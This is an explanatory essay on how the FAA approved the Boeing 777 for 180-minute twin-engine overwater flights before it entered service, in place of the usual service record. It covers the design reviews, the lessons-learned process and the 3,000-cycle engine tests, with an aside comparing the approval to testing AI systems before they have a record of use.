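# The Boeing 777's early ETOPS approval and whether testing can replace a track record

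## Why twin-engine airliners needed a service record, and why Boeing asked to do without one

The Boeing 777 is a long-range, wide-body airliner with two engines. In May 1995, before it had carried a paying passenger, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, approved the version with Pratt & Whitney engines for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. Earlier twin-engine airliners had received 180-minute approval only after years in airline service, during which the FAA could see how often their engines failed. For the 777, the FAA accepted design reviews and an unusually large test programme instead.

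ETOPS originally stood for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes. Its rules govern when a twin may fly more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at the speed it can hold on one engine. The industry called permission to do this without a service record "early ETOPS." Whether the FAA was right to accept tests in place of that record is partly a question about aviation and partly a general question about how far testing can replace a track record. The general question now also arises for AI systems, which reach their first users with test results but no history of use.

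### The 60-minute rule

A four-engine airliner that loses an engine has three left, but a twin has only one, and if that one stops over the ocean the aircraft comes down in the water. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of ETOPS, gives the failure rate of piston engines in 1952 as about one in every 4,000 flight hours, and the rate of double failures as one in every 8 million. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect a double failure every sixteen years.

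The second of those rates can be calculated from the first, and the later rules are based on the same calculation. If each engine fails *r* times per hour, a twin has 2*r* engine failures per flight hour. If reaching an airport then takes *T* hours, the chance that the other engine fails on the way is about *rT*. Multiplying the two gives 2*r*²*T* double failures per flight hour. With *r* at 1/4,000 and *T* at one hour, that is one in 8 million. A regulator can reduce this rate by keeping twins close to airports, which shortens *T*, or by requiring a low *r*.

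In 1953 the FAA's predecessor adopted the 60-minute rule. It barred airlines from flying aircraft with fewer than four engines on any route containing a point more than an hour from an adequate airport, measured at normal cruising speed with one engine out. The rule applied over deserts and ice as well as water. It allowed exceptions through the phrase "unless authorized by the Administrator", and all later approvals to fly beyond the limit have relied on that provision.

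Regulators released three-engine jets from the rule in 1964, since jet engines had proved far more reliable than piston engines, and in 1977 the FAA let some twins fly up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean. By then Airbus was selling a wide-body twin, and Boeing soon followed with the 767, which could cross the Atlantic if the rules allowed it. Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA in the early 1980s, told a Boeing vice-president that it would be "a cold day in hell" before the agency allowed twins on long ocean crossings. He doubted that a single engine could keep an aircraft flying while also powering its electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems. Boeing offered extra generators and better suppression of cargo fires, Helms softened and then left office, and in June 1985 the FAA published a way for airlines to get permission to fly twins up to 120 minutes from an airport. A revised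 version, Advisory Circular 120-42A of December 1988, raised the limit to 180 minutes. The extra hour mattered commercially because some routes, such as the US mainland to Hawaii, lay outside the 120-minute limit.

### How a twin normally earned 180 minutes

The FAA counted experience in engine-hours. Each engine adds one for every hour it runs, so a twin gathers two per hour of flight. Engineers also count cycles. A cycle is one flight, from start-up through take-off and landing to shutdown, or a simulation of one on a test stand. They need both counts because most unplanned shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, and a flight has only one take-off, however long it is.

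The main statistic was the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, usually averaged over twelve months. It includes engines that the crew switched off after a warning as well as engines that stopped on their own. A shutdown far from the destination usually leads to a diversion, an unplanned change of course to another airport.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a later notice about the 777, summarizes the normal route under AC 120-42A. An aircraft type needed a record of reliable operation over at least 250,000 engine-hours in the world fleet to qualify for 120 minutes, and normally at least another year of reliable flying at that limit to qualify for 180. The shutdown rate could be no higher than about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and about 0.02 for 180.

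An eight-hour flight by a twin uses sixteen engine-hours, as Defense Daily calculated in a similar conversion. At a rate of 0.05, an airline would see one shutdown in about 1,250 such flights, and at 0.02 one in about 3,125.

For a shutdown rate of 0.05 and a two-hour diversion, the formula above gives one double failure in 100 million flight hours. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the first of the two circulars, set exactly that ceiling for losing both engines from unrelated causes. DeSantis reports that the 0.05 threshold rested on a calculation of the risk of two unrelated shutdowns. At 0.02 with a three-hour diversion, the figure is about one in 400 million, so the FAA was asking for more than enough improvement in the engines to offset the extra hour. But because the formula squares the rate, it also magnifies any error in it. An engine that fails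 three times as often as believed carries nine times the expected risk of a double failure, which is a large part of why regulators cared so much about measuring the rate on real aircraft.

The FAA explained in 1985 that its assessment could not normally produce meaningful results with fewer than 250,000 engine hours. At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, that total would include twelve or thirteen shutdowns. At 0.02 it would include only five, a small sample for estimating an average. Thirty twin-engine aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would need about a year to accumulate the total, and a new type starts with far fewer than thirty.

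Each combination of aircraft and engine also had to accumulate its own hours. When the FAA circulated its draft in 1984, the 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines had about 277,000 hours and qualified for assessment, while the 767 with General Electric engines had about 191,000 and did not.

The FAA would accept fewer hours than it normally required if an applicant could point to "adequate compensating factors". Its two examples in 1985 were hours spread widely across the fleet and extensive experience with the same engine on another aircraft. Both are kinds of service experience, and neither suggests that the FAA had ground tests in mind.

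### What the wait was for

The simplest reason for waiting was that normal certification missed problems. The FAA conceded in *Special Conditions* (1994), the rules it eventually wrote for the 777, that past experience generally indicated a need for airline service to find and fix them. The agency also used the 250,000 hours for more than computing a rate. Its specialists reviewed every significant failure in the fleet individually and assessed whether the proposed repair would work. An engine with a mediocre early record could still qualify once its maker had corrected the causes.

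Waiting also limited the harm that faults could do before they were found. During that time, passengers flew on the new engines only within an hour of an airport, so a shutdown meant a short flight on one engine and an inconvenient landing.

Some of the trouble in the first months of ETOPS came from airline maintenance and had little to do with design. An FAA official admitted surprise at how often engines had problems, and DeSantis describes three cases in which maintenance errors led to oil shortages that forced crews to shut down an engine. In one case, mechanics had failed to tighten an accessory on a gearbox, and the oil leaked out. Factory testing would not have caught that fault, because someone at the airline introduced it later.

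Errors of this kind also weaken the double-failure calculation, which assumes that the two engines fail for unrelated reasons. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with about half the fuel it needed after its crew converted units incorrectly. Both engines stopped, and the captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed on a former air force base. The lack of fuel would have stopped four engines too. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines of a twin creates a similar hazard. The maintenance checklist in Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), a guide for airlines, still includes limits on working on both engines at once.

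For these reasons the FAA required two separate approvals. Type design approval is a finding that a particular aircraft and engine combination is suitable for ETOPS. Operational approval is permission for a particular airline to fly the routes. The standard wording in an approved aircraft's flight manual stated that type design approval "does not constitute approval to conduct extended range operations". To get operational approval, an airline normally needed twelve consecutive months of experience with the aircraft and engine combination, and another year at 120 minutes before it could go to 180. It had to satisfy the FAA about its maintenance, crew training and flight planning. It also had to show, on a flight with FAA observers or in an acceptable simulation, that its crews could handle the loss of an engine and a serious electrical failure.

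Both approvals had the same two aims, which the FAA sums up as "preclude and protect". Precluding a diversion means having engines and systems that seldom fail, and maintenance that catches wear before it causes a failure. Protecting a diversion means making sure the aircraft and everyone in it arrive safely. To protect diversions, the 1985 circular required a twin to have at least three independent sources of alternating-current power, and cargo-fire protection that lasted for the longest diversion plus fifteen minutes of holding and a landing. The twin also had to carry enough fuel to lose an engine and cabin pressure simultaneously at the worst point on the route, then fly a long way at low altitude, where engines burn more.

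A service record is good evidence on the first aim but poor evidence on the second, because long diversions are rare. From May 1985 to December 1986, airlines made about 13,000 ETOPS flights. Twenty-five had a reportable event, and only six of those events occurred more than an hour from an airport. In a 1987 study commissioned by the FAA, Robert Simpson and Raymond Ausrotas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the agency for not making airlines practise long flights on one engine. According to DeSantis, they thought it odd that passengers might be aboard the first time anyone actually flew the approved procedure. Some airlines had practised such flights voluntarily and found problems to fix. A regulator could learn more about the second aim from a deliberate test than from years of uneventful flying.

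### Boeing's request

By the late 1980s, airlines were looking to replace their older long-haul aircraft. McDonnell Douglas, an American rival of Boeing, offered the three-engine MD-11, and Airbus offered the four-engine A340. Boeing entered last with the 777. It gave the aircraft two very large engines because two burn less fuel, cause less drag and need less maintenance than three or four of comparable total power.

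The drawback was the delay. An airline could fly an MD-11 or an A340 across the Pacific on the day of delivery, because the 60-minute rule did not apply to either. The 777 had the range for such routes, but under AC 120-42A it would have spent its first years mostly on domestic ones. Its buyers would have waited a year for 120-minute approval and two for 180-minute approval, while paying for range they could not use. Boeing was also offering the aircraft with a choice of engines from Pratt & Whitney, General Electric and Rolls-Royce, so on the normal terms each version would have needed its own 250,000 hours.

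Pratt & Whitney had already lost an order because its engine lacked a sufficient service record. The Australian airline Qantas wanted to start ETOPS flights as soon as possible, but Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 was about a year short of the necessary hours, so Qantas bought General Electric's engine instead. The requirement also created a circular problem that must have worried Boeing much more than one lost engine order. An aircraft gathers hours only if airlines buy it, but airlines that want a long-haul aircraft right away have little reason to buy one that must first gather hours.

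In 1988, the year the FAA made 180-minute approval possible, Boeing began an internal study of what might replace the service requirement. On 6 July 1989 Phil Condit, a senior Boeing executive, issued a policy that every new or derivative Boeing twin would support 180-minute ETOPS from its entry into service. In the early 1980s manufacturers had not made a low shutdown rate a priority during development. They put engines into service and improved them as faults appeared, and the rate came down over the following years. Boeing reasoned that engineers could do this work sooner, and proposed to deliver an aircraft that was already "mature", with the faults found and corrected before it carried passengers.

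That argument applies better to the aircraft than to the airline, as the FAA noticed. Late in 1989, Boeing held a symposium on early ETOPS at the Museum of Flight in Seattle, where Tony Broderick, an associate administrator of the FAA, promised to keep an open mind. But he pointed out that operators' experience had also given the agency confidence in their maintenance, dispatch and crew training. "Eliminating this phase cannot be done without thought, preparation, and analysis," he said.

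The FAA had reason to be cautious, because engine makers had brought it at least two earlier proposals for early approval and both had failed. One engine "simply did not live up to expectations". The other also disappointed, even though its shutdown rate was very low at first.

Boeing held a second symposium in May 1990 and applied for the 777's type certificate, the basic approval of the design, on 18 June. It wanted the FAA to make the ETOPS finding when it issued the certificate. The FAA had no procedure for this and would have to write special conditions for the 777. Broderick told the industry that in 1990 he would not have signed a contract to buy or sell an aircraft that depended on 180-minute approval "out of the box". Boeing launched the 777 that October.

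## Design reviews and lessons from earlier aircraft

The FAA took almost four years to write the missing procedure. It published a draft in May 1993, received comments from seven parties, and issued Special Conditions 25-ANM-84 on 18 May 1994. The FAA writes special conditions for a single aircraft design when its general rules do not cover a novel feature, which is usually part of the aircraft but in this case was the early approval.

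In place of a service record, the FAA asked for five things:

1. Design for reliability: Boeing had to design the engines and their installation so that faults would not lead to shutdowns.
2. Lessons learned: it had to prevent the problems that had caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier aircraft.
3. Test requirements: these included a ground test of 3,000 simulated flights for each type of engine, and 1,000 flights by a complete aircraft.
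4. Demonstrated reliability: failures in the flight tests had to resemble, in type and frequency, those on twins that already held 180-minute approval.
5. Problem tracking: Boeing had to report and fix any problem that could affect ETOPS safety, both before approval and for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

The FAA said that none of these was sufficient by itself, but that together they provided "an acceptable substitute for actual airline service experience". It offered no calculation to support this, and it is hard to see how one could be done. The argument is that each element catches some of what the others miss. The word "substitute" is also slightly inaccurate for problem tracking, which covered as many engine-hours as the service record it was helping to replace. The agency would still study the 777's early service closely, but passengers would already be flying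 up to three hours from an airport.

Engineers do most of the work on design for reliability and lessons learned before there is an aircraft to test.

### From tolerating shutdowns to preventing them

Part 25, the FAA's design rules for large airliners, takes a "fail-safe" approach to engines. No single failure, and no probable combination of failures, may endanger continued flight and landing. An aircraft that can fly safely on its remaining engine meets that standard no matter how often the other one shuts down. The FAA believed this was why manufacturers had not made preventing shutdowns a priority.

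Airlines had their own financial reasons to want fewer engine shutdowns. DeSantis describes a seminar in about 1991 at which airline staff put the average cost of one shutdown at $850,000, while an industry study estimated an airline's average yearly profit per aircraft at about $639,000. But the certification rules did not make reducing shutdowns a design requirement.

For the 777, the FAA added a requirement to design the propulsion system so that failures would not shut down an engine. It considered the lack of such a requirement the only real gap in Part 25 for a new ETOPS twin, provided that Boeing kept long diversions in mind when it applied the other rules. One commenter wanted the FAA to specify features too, such as the ability to cruise at 22,000 feet on one engine, or a list of the equipment that backup electrical power must run. The FAA refused because a fixed list might not suit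 the aircraft if the design changed. Instead it required Boeing to state how it had addressed certain subjects, including fuel warnings, communications and single-engine altitude. This left the designers free to find better solutions, but made the approval depend more on the FAA's ability to judge those solutions.

To prevent engine shutdowns, Boeing set a "budget" for the expected shutdown rate and required each component to stay within its share, according to DeSantis. The allocation below is invented to illustrate how such a budget works. It starts from the 180-minute standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or 20 per million.

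| Part of the propulsion system | Illustrative allowance (shutdowns per million engine-hours) |
|---|---|
| Compressor, combustor, turbines and main bearings | 6 |
| Oil system | 4 |
| Fuel system and engine controls | 4 |
| Gearbox, and the generators and pumps it drives | 2 |
| Sensors and false warnings | 1 |
| Reserve for causes nobody has foreseen | 3 |
| Total | 20 |

Suppose an oil-pressure sensor fails 50 times per million hours, and each failure gives a false low reading that leads the crew to shut down a healthy engine. The fail-safe rule allows a single sensor because the aircraft can land on the other engine. But that sensor alone would cause two and a half times as many shutdowns as the budget allows for the whole engine.

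A second sensor would let the crew shut the engine down only if both read low. On an eight-hour flight each sensor has a 1 in 2,500 chance of failing, so both fail on about one flight in 6.25 million. That is one false shutdown in 50 million engine-hours, or 0.02 per million, which is well within the limit. This assumes that mechanics replace a failed sensor before the next flight and that nothing disables both sensors together.

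The budget's accuracy depended on the failure rates that engineers put into it. The FAA said that manufacturers' predictions for mature components had generally proved cautious when compared with later service. It said that where a component did worse than predicted, the cause was mostly a basic flaw in its design or manufacture, and random failures contributed little. If that is right, the main danger was from flaws that the budget left out because nobody knew about them. The budget helped Boeing choose between designs, but meeting it on paper did not earn approval, because the FAA set no numerical shutdown rate in the special conditions.

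### Searching the record of earlier aircraft

For what the FAA called the relevant experience assessment, Boeing had to list the design, manufacturing and operational problems that its earlier aircraft had suffered in each system important to ETOPS. It also had to include suppliers' experience with their own equipment and, where available, the records of similar components on other manufacturers' aircraft. For each problem, it had to identify the change that would prevent a repetition on the 777 and define any new or tougher tests needed to show that the change worked. Boeing could not get approval until the tests and analyses had confirmed the fixes.

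Pratt & Whitney, for example, had traced some engine shutdowns on ETOPS aircraft to frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts. An entry for a broken clamp might have listed a stronger clamp as the fix. Engineers could then have checked the new clamp in the vibration test that the FAA required on the complete installed engine to find resonances strong enough to break parts or fluid lines.

The FAA expected a new design to bring some unforeseen faults. It reasoned that eliminating old faults would offset the new ones, so the aircraft would be no less reliable overall. The reserve in the illustrative budget is based on the same idea.

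In *The Boeing 777*, Wolf Glende (1997), Boeing's chief engineer for systems on the programme, describes an extensive search of service history in which engineers identified existing problems, found their root causes and chose design solutions. He also notes that Boeing might go as long as fifteen years between new aircraft programmes, by which time many of the people who had learned the lessons could have left, a problem that a written assessment cannot fully solve.

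Boeing put designers in the same teams as manufacturing and maintenance staff, often with representatives of suppliers and airlines. At the peak it had 238 of these teams. They assembled the aircraft on computers to check that parts fitted and that mechanics could reach them, and they held five formal reviews during the two-year design phase. Glende reports that design changes and problems with fit fell by roughly 60 to 90 per cent compared with the 767. This is good evidence of careful design but much weaker evidence about engine shutdowns, because a part that fits perfectly can still crack after a thousand flights.

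Glende does not name any individual fix that came out of the search. The best-documented case of Boeing building on an earlier aircraft is the 777's electrical system. Boeing had designed it by 1992, two years before the FAA issued the special conditions, so it probably owes more to the company's experience with the 767 than to the formal assessment. According to *Evolution of the Boeing 777 Electrical Power System* (Tenning, 1992), the engineers began with an enlarged version of the 767's system and built in ETOPS capability from the start instead of adding it later. Among other changes, they arranged for the first officer's flight instruments to keep working after the loss of all the main generators.

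The 777 has a main generator on each engine and another on the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies power when the engines cannot. Boeing added a separate backup system with another generator on each engine. *Electric Power Generating System for the Boeing 777 Airplane* (1991) compares the resulting redundancy to that of a three-engine aircraft, even with the auxiliary unit out of action. If one engine stops, the other still drives two generators, the same number that a three-engine aircraft with one generator per engine would have left.

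That change makes a diversion safer but no less likely. Pratt & Whitney provides an example of prevention. In the mid-1990s its PW4000 engines were suffering from surges (sudden disruptions of the airflow through the engine), cracked compressor blades, fractured fan blades and failed gearbox bearings. Guy Norris, an aviation journalist, reported that the company was solving most of these problems with modifications based on improvements it had developed for the larger engines of the 777 and the Airbus A330. The 777's engine evidently dealt with some known weaknesses better than the engines already in service did.

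### Failure analyses for a three-hour diversion

Certification already required failure analyses, in which engineers work out what would happen if a component failed, how likely the failure is, and what else would have to go wrong to endanger the aircraft. The FAA told Boeing to extend these analyses to cover a 180-minute diversion on one engine, followed by 15 minutes of holding near the airport.

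A longer diversion gives equipment more time to fail. If a generator fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing it during a one-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000. Over 195 minutes it rises to about 1 in 3,100. The effects of a failure can also build up. A crew may cope well for half an hour with a fault that needs constant attention but badly after three hours, so Boeing had to consider crew workload. It also had to justify its maintenance assumptions, because a hidden fault in a backup system can go undetected until the next inspection.

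Glende says that Boeing went beyond the usual analysis of one system at a time and examined how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Engineers checked that functions such as the stall warning would work in normal and failed conditions, and pilots led a review of the procedures. Boeing also tried to minimise cockpit messages. A false or unnecessary warning can cause a diversion, just as a broken part can, and the FAA had specifically asked for cockpit systems that would avoid this.

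One commenter was concerned that an engine might seize. Air flowing through a failed engine normally keeps its blades turning, but if they lock, less air gets through and drag increases. The commenter wanted wind-tunnel data on how much this would affect a diversion. The FAA replied that the normal ETOPS fuel reserves would cover the extra drag, but gave no figures.

The most useful safeguard may have been the requirement that Boeing submit its failure analyses before the special ETOPS tests began, because this committed Boeing to predictions that the tests could contradict. The Reliability Assessment Board, the FAA panel that would judge the results, then had to confirm that the failures in the test programme were consistent with the assumptions in those analyses.

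### New designs and derivative ones

Past failures are most informative about designs that resemble the ones that failed. A commenter on the FAA's draft claimed "substantial evidence" that the lessons-learned process stops being fully effective once a product differs enough from its predecessors, and added that new technology has no previous failures to study. The commenter asked the FAA to make Boeing show that past experience applied to each part of the new design, with comparison tests where the differences were significant. The commenter also asked the FAA to state how much actual service a completely new design would need.

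The FAA agreed that past experience might stop being relevant beyond a certain point, but it did not change the conditions. It replied that removing a troublesome component can be a good fix, and that some lessons are general enough to apply to new technology, such as designing electrical connectors so that a mechanic cannot plug them into the wrong places. Experience of introducing earlier technologies might also improve manufacturing and quality control. Boeing also had to test any technology that was new to it, so the assessment did not have to be the only evidence.

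This reply deals well with old faults but poorly with new ones. If Boeing removes a valve that used to stick, its replacement may fail in some other way, and rules about connectors don't show how a new material ages. The FAA was in effect relying on tests wherever experience ran out, which fits its view that no single element was enough. But Boeing was supposed to derive many of its special tests from the record of past problems, so where that record held nothing relevant, its engineers also had less idea what to test for. Only broad tests, such as the long engine runs and the simulated airline flights, could make up for that.

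Another commenter argued that only products very similar to earlier ones had ever entered service with stable reliability at the 180-minute standard, never a completely new combination of aircraft and engine. The FAA rejected the distinction, saying that the industry had never agreed on how to separate new engines from derivative ones and that, in a sense, every engine since the first turbines was a derivative. DeSantis makes a related case for early ETOPS, arguing that manufacturers had put new engines into service many times before, so they knew what service involved and could simulate it.

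The FAA cited the Airbus A320, an entirely new twin, as a counterexample. Four months after it entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the 180-minute limit of 0.02, and the rate did not fall to that limit until the sixteenth month. But the A320 had only two shutdowns in its first two years. One shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours produces a rate of 0.14, so the early figure mostly reflected how little the fleet had flown. The FAA concluded that the aircraft had been reliable from the beginning.

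The arithmetic is right, but the example does not address the commenter's point. The A320 was a new aircraft with a derivative engine, a version of the CFM56 family already flying on the Boeing 737.

European regulators did distinguish between derivative and new engines. DeSantis reports that they would allow the 777 to fly 120-minute routes at launch if it met strict requirements, but would extend this to 180 minutes only after 20,000 hours with the Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines. They wanted 50,000 hours for General Electric's GE90, which was not derived from an existing engine. Another commenter had proposed the same two thresholds to the FAA without success. According to FlightGlobal, the Pratt & Whitney version of the A330 gained its 180-minute approval after 20,000 engine-hours in service. Even the GE90's threshold was only a fifth of the usual 250,000 hours, so the Europeans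 also gave a great deal of credit for design and testing. They disagreed with the FAA about whether any service experience should still be required.

Later experience does not fully support either side. Norris reported that the FAA's board put off a decision on the GE90's ETOPS plan after one of the engines surged and damaged its fan during pre-delivery flight tests of a British Airways 777. Once the engine was in service, however, its worst twelve-month shutdown rate was only slightly higher than those of the other two engines.

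The 737-700, Boeing's next derivative of the 737, used another CFM56 engine, and its predecessor had an excellent record. Boeing applied the lessons-learned process and ran a 3,000-cycle engine test. According to the FAA's 2003 review, the aircraft still had six engine shutdowns between May and July 1998, from three different causes, and its shutdown rate exceeded even the limit for 120-minute approval. The FAA concluded that the design and test elements "do not assure" the reliability that service experience would establish. In its view, they provide a design good enough for the regulator and manufacturer to manage the remaining problems safely as they appear, a more modest and more defensible claim than the 1994 wording might suggest.

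The FAA kept the lessons-learned requirement and later wrote it into its general rules for engines. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) Eligibility for Turbine Engines* (2010), a manufacturer with adequate records normally has to review the past ten years. The review must include failures during taxiing or maintenance runs if they could also have happened in flight. A derivative engine, defined as a closely related successor within an existing family, needs a new endurance test if changes to features such as its fan, bearings or compressor stages alter its vibration so much that the original test no longer represents it. For that one test, manufacturers now have to consider whether old evidence still applies to a new design, much as the commenter had asked in 1994.

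## The 3,000-cycle engine tests

For the main ground test, Pratt & Whitney, General Electric and Rolls-Royce each had to run one engine through 3,000 simulated flights. The engine had to match the design Boeing was submitting for certification, and it ran inside its complete nacelle, the housing that encloses an engine, with all its attached equipment. Pipes and sensors can also cause shutdowns, and engineers would have learned little about them from testing a bare engine. Boeing later asked the FAA to delete the word "complete" from the nacelle requirement. The FAA refused, saying in the Federal Register (2003) that someone might take the change as permission to leave out a working thrust reverser.

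### What the engines went through

The 1994 special conditions required "equivalent airplane operational cycles" and left the details to a plan that the FAA had to approve. The FAA's 2010 guidance on the later, general version of the test describes what a cycle should contain. The engine starts, idles, and runs through taxi, take-off, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing, then applies reverse thrust and shuts down. Meanwhile it supplies compressed air and drives generators and pumps, as it would in flight. About a third of the cycles add the load of the anti-icing system, and at least 50 begin after the engine has stood for three hours or more. Airlines often take off at less than full thrust, so the test uses the mix of thrust settings expected in the first two years of service.

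The test also simulated long diversions. According to Aviation Week's *PW4084 Endurance Test Includes Three ETOPS Simulations*, Pratt & Whitney ran its 777 engine three times for three hours each at maximum continuous thrust, the highest setting an engine may hold without a time limit. The later guidance calls for spacing the three diversions roughly evenly, with the last in the final 100 cycles, when the engine is most worn. It adds 15 minutes of holding and a one-minute go-around, an aborted landing in which the crew climbs away for another attempt.

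For the separate vibration test, the FAA defined the "installed engine" as everything from the engine to the point where its supporting strut meets the wing. Resonance depends on the mass and stiffness of the whole assembly, so a pipe that is safe on a test stand could vibrate until it breaks on an aircraft.

The FAA expected the 777's tests to include high vibration, but set no figure for it in 1994. Under the later rules, engineers deliberately unbalance the engine's rotors before the 3,000 cycles begin. For the low-speed and high-speed rotors, the vibration must average at least 90 per cent of the maximum that the manufacturer recommends for engines in service. The guidance calculates this average as

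*A*ₑ = [(*C*₁*A*₁^5.68 + *C*₂*A*₂^5.68 + …) / *C*]^(1/5.68)

where *A*₁ is the vibration level during the first stretch of the test, *C*₁ is the number of cycles in that stretch, and *C* is the total number of cycles. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly fatigue damage in engine metals rises with vibration. One cycle at 90 per cent of the limit does about 28 times as much damage as one at 50 per cent. By this measure, 3,000 cycles on the unbalanced engine equal about 85,000 on an engine vibrating at half the limit. But the calculation covers only vibration fatigue. The engine still heats up and cools down only 3,000 times.

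The auxiliary power unit also had to complete 3,000 cycles if Boeing wanted to count it as backup power. Norris and Kingsley-Jones, reviewing the 777's first year in service for Flight International, report that the unit had undergone more than 20,000 hours of testing and 22,000 starts before the aircraft entered service. A year later its maker, AlliedSignal, gave its mean time between failures as 33,000 hours. The units had flown only a little over 30,000 hours in total, so that figure probably reflected a single failure. This early record was good but far too short to establish an average.

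Airline mechanics also took part in the ground work. In March 1995, British Airways engineers went to General Electric's site at Peebles, Ohio, and practised replacing engine components in front of FAA inspectors. This at least let the FAA see whether people outside the factory could follow the procedures.

### How long the tests took

Boeing began flight trials of the 777 with Pratt & Whitney's PW4084 on 29 December 1994, Flight International reported. Aviation Week's *FAA Approves 777 ETOPS Tests* says the FAA let Boeing start when the engine's ground tests were half complete. Pratt & Whitney finished the 3,000 cycles in late January. If about 1,500 cycles remained when the flights began, the company ran about 50 a day. Even working around the clock, it would have had less than half an hour for each simulated flight, so the tests must have left out most of the cruise.

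Aviation Week's *Red Light, Green Light* reported that General Electric would begin the GE90's flight trials only after engineers had taken the 3,000-cycle engine apart and inspected it. The engineers expected to start the trials in late February or early March 1996, but the flights began on 30 March, according to FlightGlobal. The original December 1995 target for the GE90's approval had already passed. Inspecting the engine first gave General Electric a chance to act on what it found before the flights began, which Pratt & Whitney did not have. Rolls-Royce completed its cycles on the Trent 800 while a Cathay Pacific 777 was already making ETOPS test flights.

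The companies converted the same 3,000 cycles into different lengths of service. Pratt & Whitney's test represented six years, according to Aviation Week's *Pratt&Whitney's 777 engine finishes 3,000-cycle ground test*, while Flight International put Rolls-Royce's at almost four. Those figures imply 500 and about 750 flights a year, respectively. United's 777s flew an average of 10.5 hours a day in their first year, enough for 500 flights of nearly eight hours or 750 of about five, so both conversions are reasonable for a long-haul aircraft. An aircraft making four short flights a day would reach 3,000 cycles in about two years.

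### Why 3,000

The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because, on the aircraft it had already assessed for ETOPS, 99 per cent of the problems that led to engine shutdowns had occurred by then. It concluded that the engine and aircraft tests together would reveal "virtually all potential causes of inflight shutdowns".

An earlier trade report gave the share as 97 per cent. In 2003 the FAA cited Boeing data, available when it wrote the original conditions, showing that 95 per cent of new significant failure modes had appeared on propulsion systems with 3,000 cycles or fewer. A failure mode is a way in which something breaks, and it can be significant without having shut down an engine, so the 95 and 99 per cent figures may both be right. Still, the 95 per cent figure leaves one failure mode in twenty to appear later, compared with one problem in a hundred under the 99 per cent figure.

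All these percentages depend on how old the engines in the sample were. If few had run much beyond 3,000 cycles, problems that develop later would have had little chance to appear, and the early share would be high regardless of how the engines aged. The FAA did not give the engines' ages when it published the 99 per cent figure, but it was probably right that most problems come early. Even a commenter who opposed part of its test plan said that new problems were more likely to show up on engines with little use than on mature ones.

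A bigger difficulty is that the 99 per cent figure describes fleets, but the test used one engine. Suppose a manufacturing fault affects one engine in twenty and causes a shutdown within 3,000 cycles. A fleet of thirty twins has sixty engines, so about three will have the fault, and there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. A single test engine has a 5 per cent chance of having it. The fault would count as an early problem in the FAA's statistic, but the ground test would probably miss it.

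Boeing later gave the FAA evidence that differences between engines mattered. The special conditions required a high-cycle engine on the test aircraft for at least half of the 1,000 flights, and nine reportable problems arose during those parts of the three programmes. Boeing attributed all nine to variation in manufacturing and assembly, not to the engines' age. It therefore argued that flying a high-cycle engine was unnecessary and that testing more aircraft would be more useful. The same evidence is a reason to be cautious about a ground test on one engine.

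The FAA described the test engine as representative of a high-time engine, one of the most heavily used that would exist if the 777 had earned its 180-minute approval in the normal way. That description is fair, but a fleet gathers far more experience than a single engine. Even if every simulated flight had lasted eight hours, 3,000 flights would have totaled 24,000 engine-hours, about a tenth of the usual 250,000. The PW4084 probably ran for much less time than that.

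A test stand near sea level also cannot reproduce the cold, thin air at cruising altitude, where water trapped in a component may freeze or a moving part may stick. The FAA acknowledged this limit in 1994, and it was the reason for putting a high-cycle engine on the test aircraft.

Engines in airline service would eventually pass 3,000 cycles, so the FAA required Boeing to arrange continued testing. One representative engine of each type had to stay ahead of the most-used engine in the fleet for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of service. If a part tended to wear out at 5,000 cycles, engineers might discover this in ground testing first. A commenter persuaded the FAA to require that this programme be in place for approval.

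Later, more powerful versions of the three engines did not have to repeat the full 3,000 cycles. The FAA accepted the original results because the hardware was similar, and asked for smaller tests of the changes. This made the quality of the first test matter more, since the FAA also relied on it for engines that did not exist when it was run. Under the 2010 guidance, manufacturers should run the test at the highest take-off thrust for which they want ETOPS eligibility, which reduces the need to apply its results to more powerful versions.

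### What the engineers found

After the PW4084's run, David Crow, who was in charge of Pratt & Whitney's high-thrust engines, reported "virtually no problems", according to Aviation Week's *Pratt&Whitney's PW4084 turbofan*. But the company did find a weakness at some point in its ETOPS tests. In 1997 Norris reported that it was replacing vanes in the fifth stage of the low-pressure turbine on the PW4077, a lower-thrust version of the engine already flying on the 777. Vanes are fixed blades that guide hot gas onto the rotating ones.

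Tom Davenport, the vice-president responsible for the PW4000 programme, said, "We saw this in the validation tests for ETOPS," which could mean ground or flight tests. The company had told each operator about the coming change by the time the operator received its aircraft. Japan Air Lines confirmed that it had learned of the vanes at its first delivery, in February 1996.

According to Boeing, the vane change caused 11 of the 15 engine removals on Pratt & Whitney-powered 777s in 1996, and 16 of the 34 in 1997 up to the time it reported the figures. More than half of the removals were due to a part that the manufacturer already knew was weak. A removal on the ground is expensive, but much less dangerous than a shutdown over the ocean. The test therefore succeeded as a safety measure, but its result gave less support to Boeing's promise of a mature aircraft at delivery, because airlines were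 still receiving engines that needed rework.

### The minor deviations

Pratt & Whitney recognised the vanes as a problem, but the FAA reported in 2003 that engineers had seen other warning signs in the test engines and had not followed them up.

The evidence came from teardown inspections, in which engineers take a tested engine apart to look for wear, cracks and other signs of coming failure. The FAA later compared the 3,000-cycle results for all three original engine types with what had happened in service. It concluded that Boeing and the engine makers could have discovered most of the early engine failure modes by inspecting and analysing the test hardware more thoroughly. The original teardown reports described some of the part conditions that later caused shutdowns or diversions. The engineers had classed these as "minor deviations from normal", so nobody had to investigate how they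 might progress before the FAA approved the aircraft.

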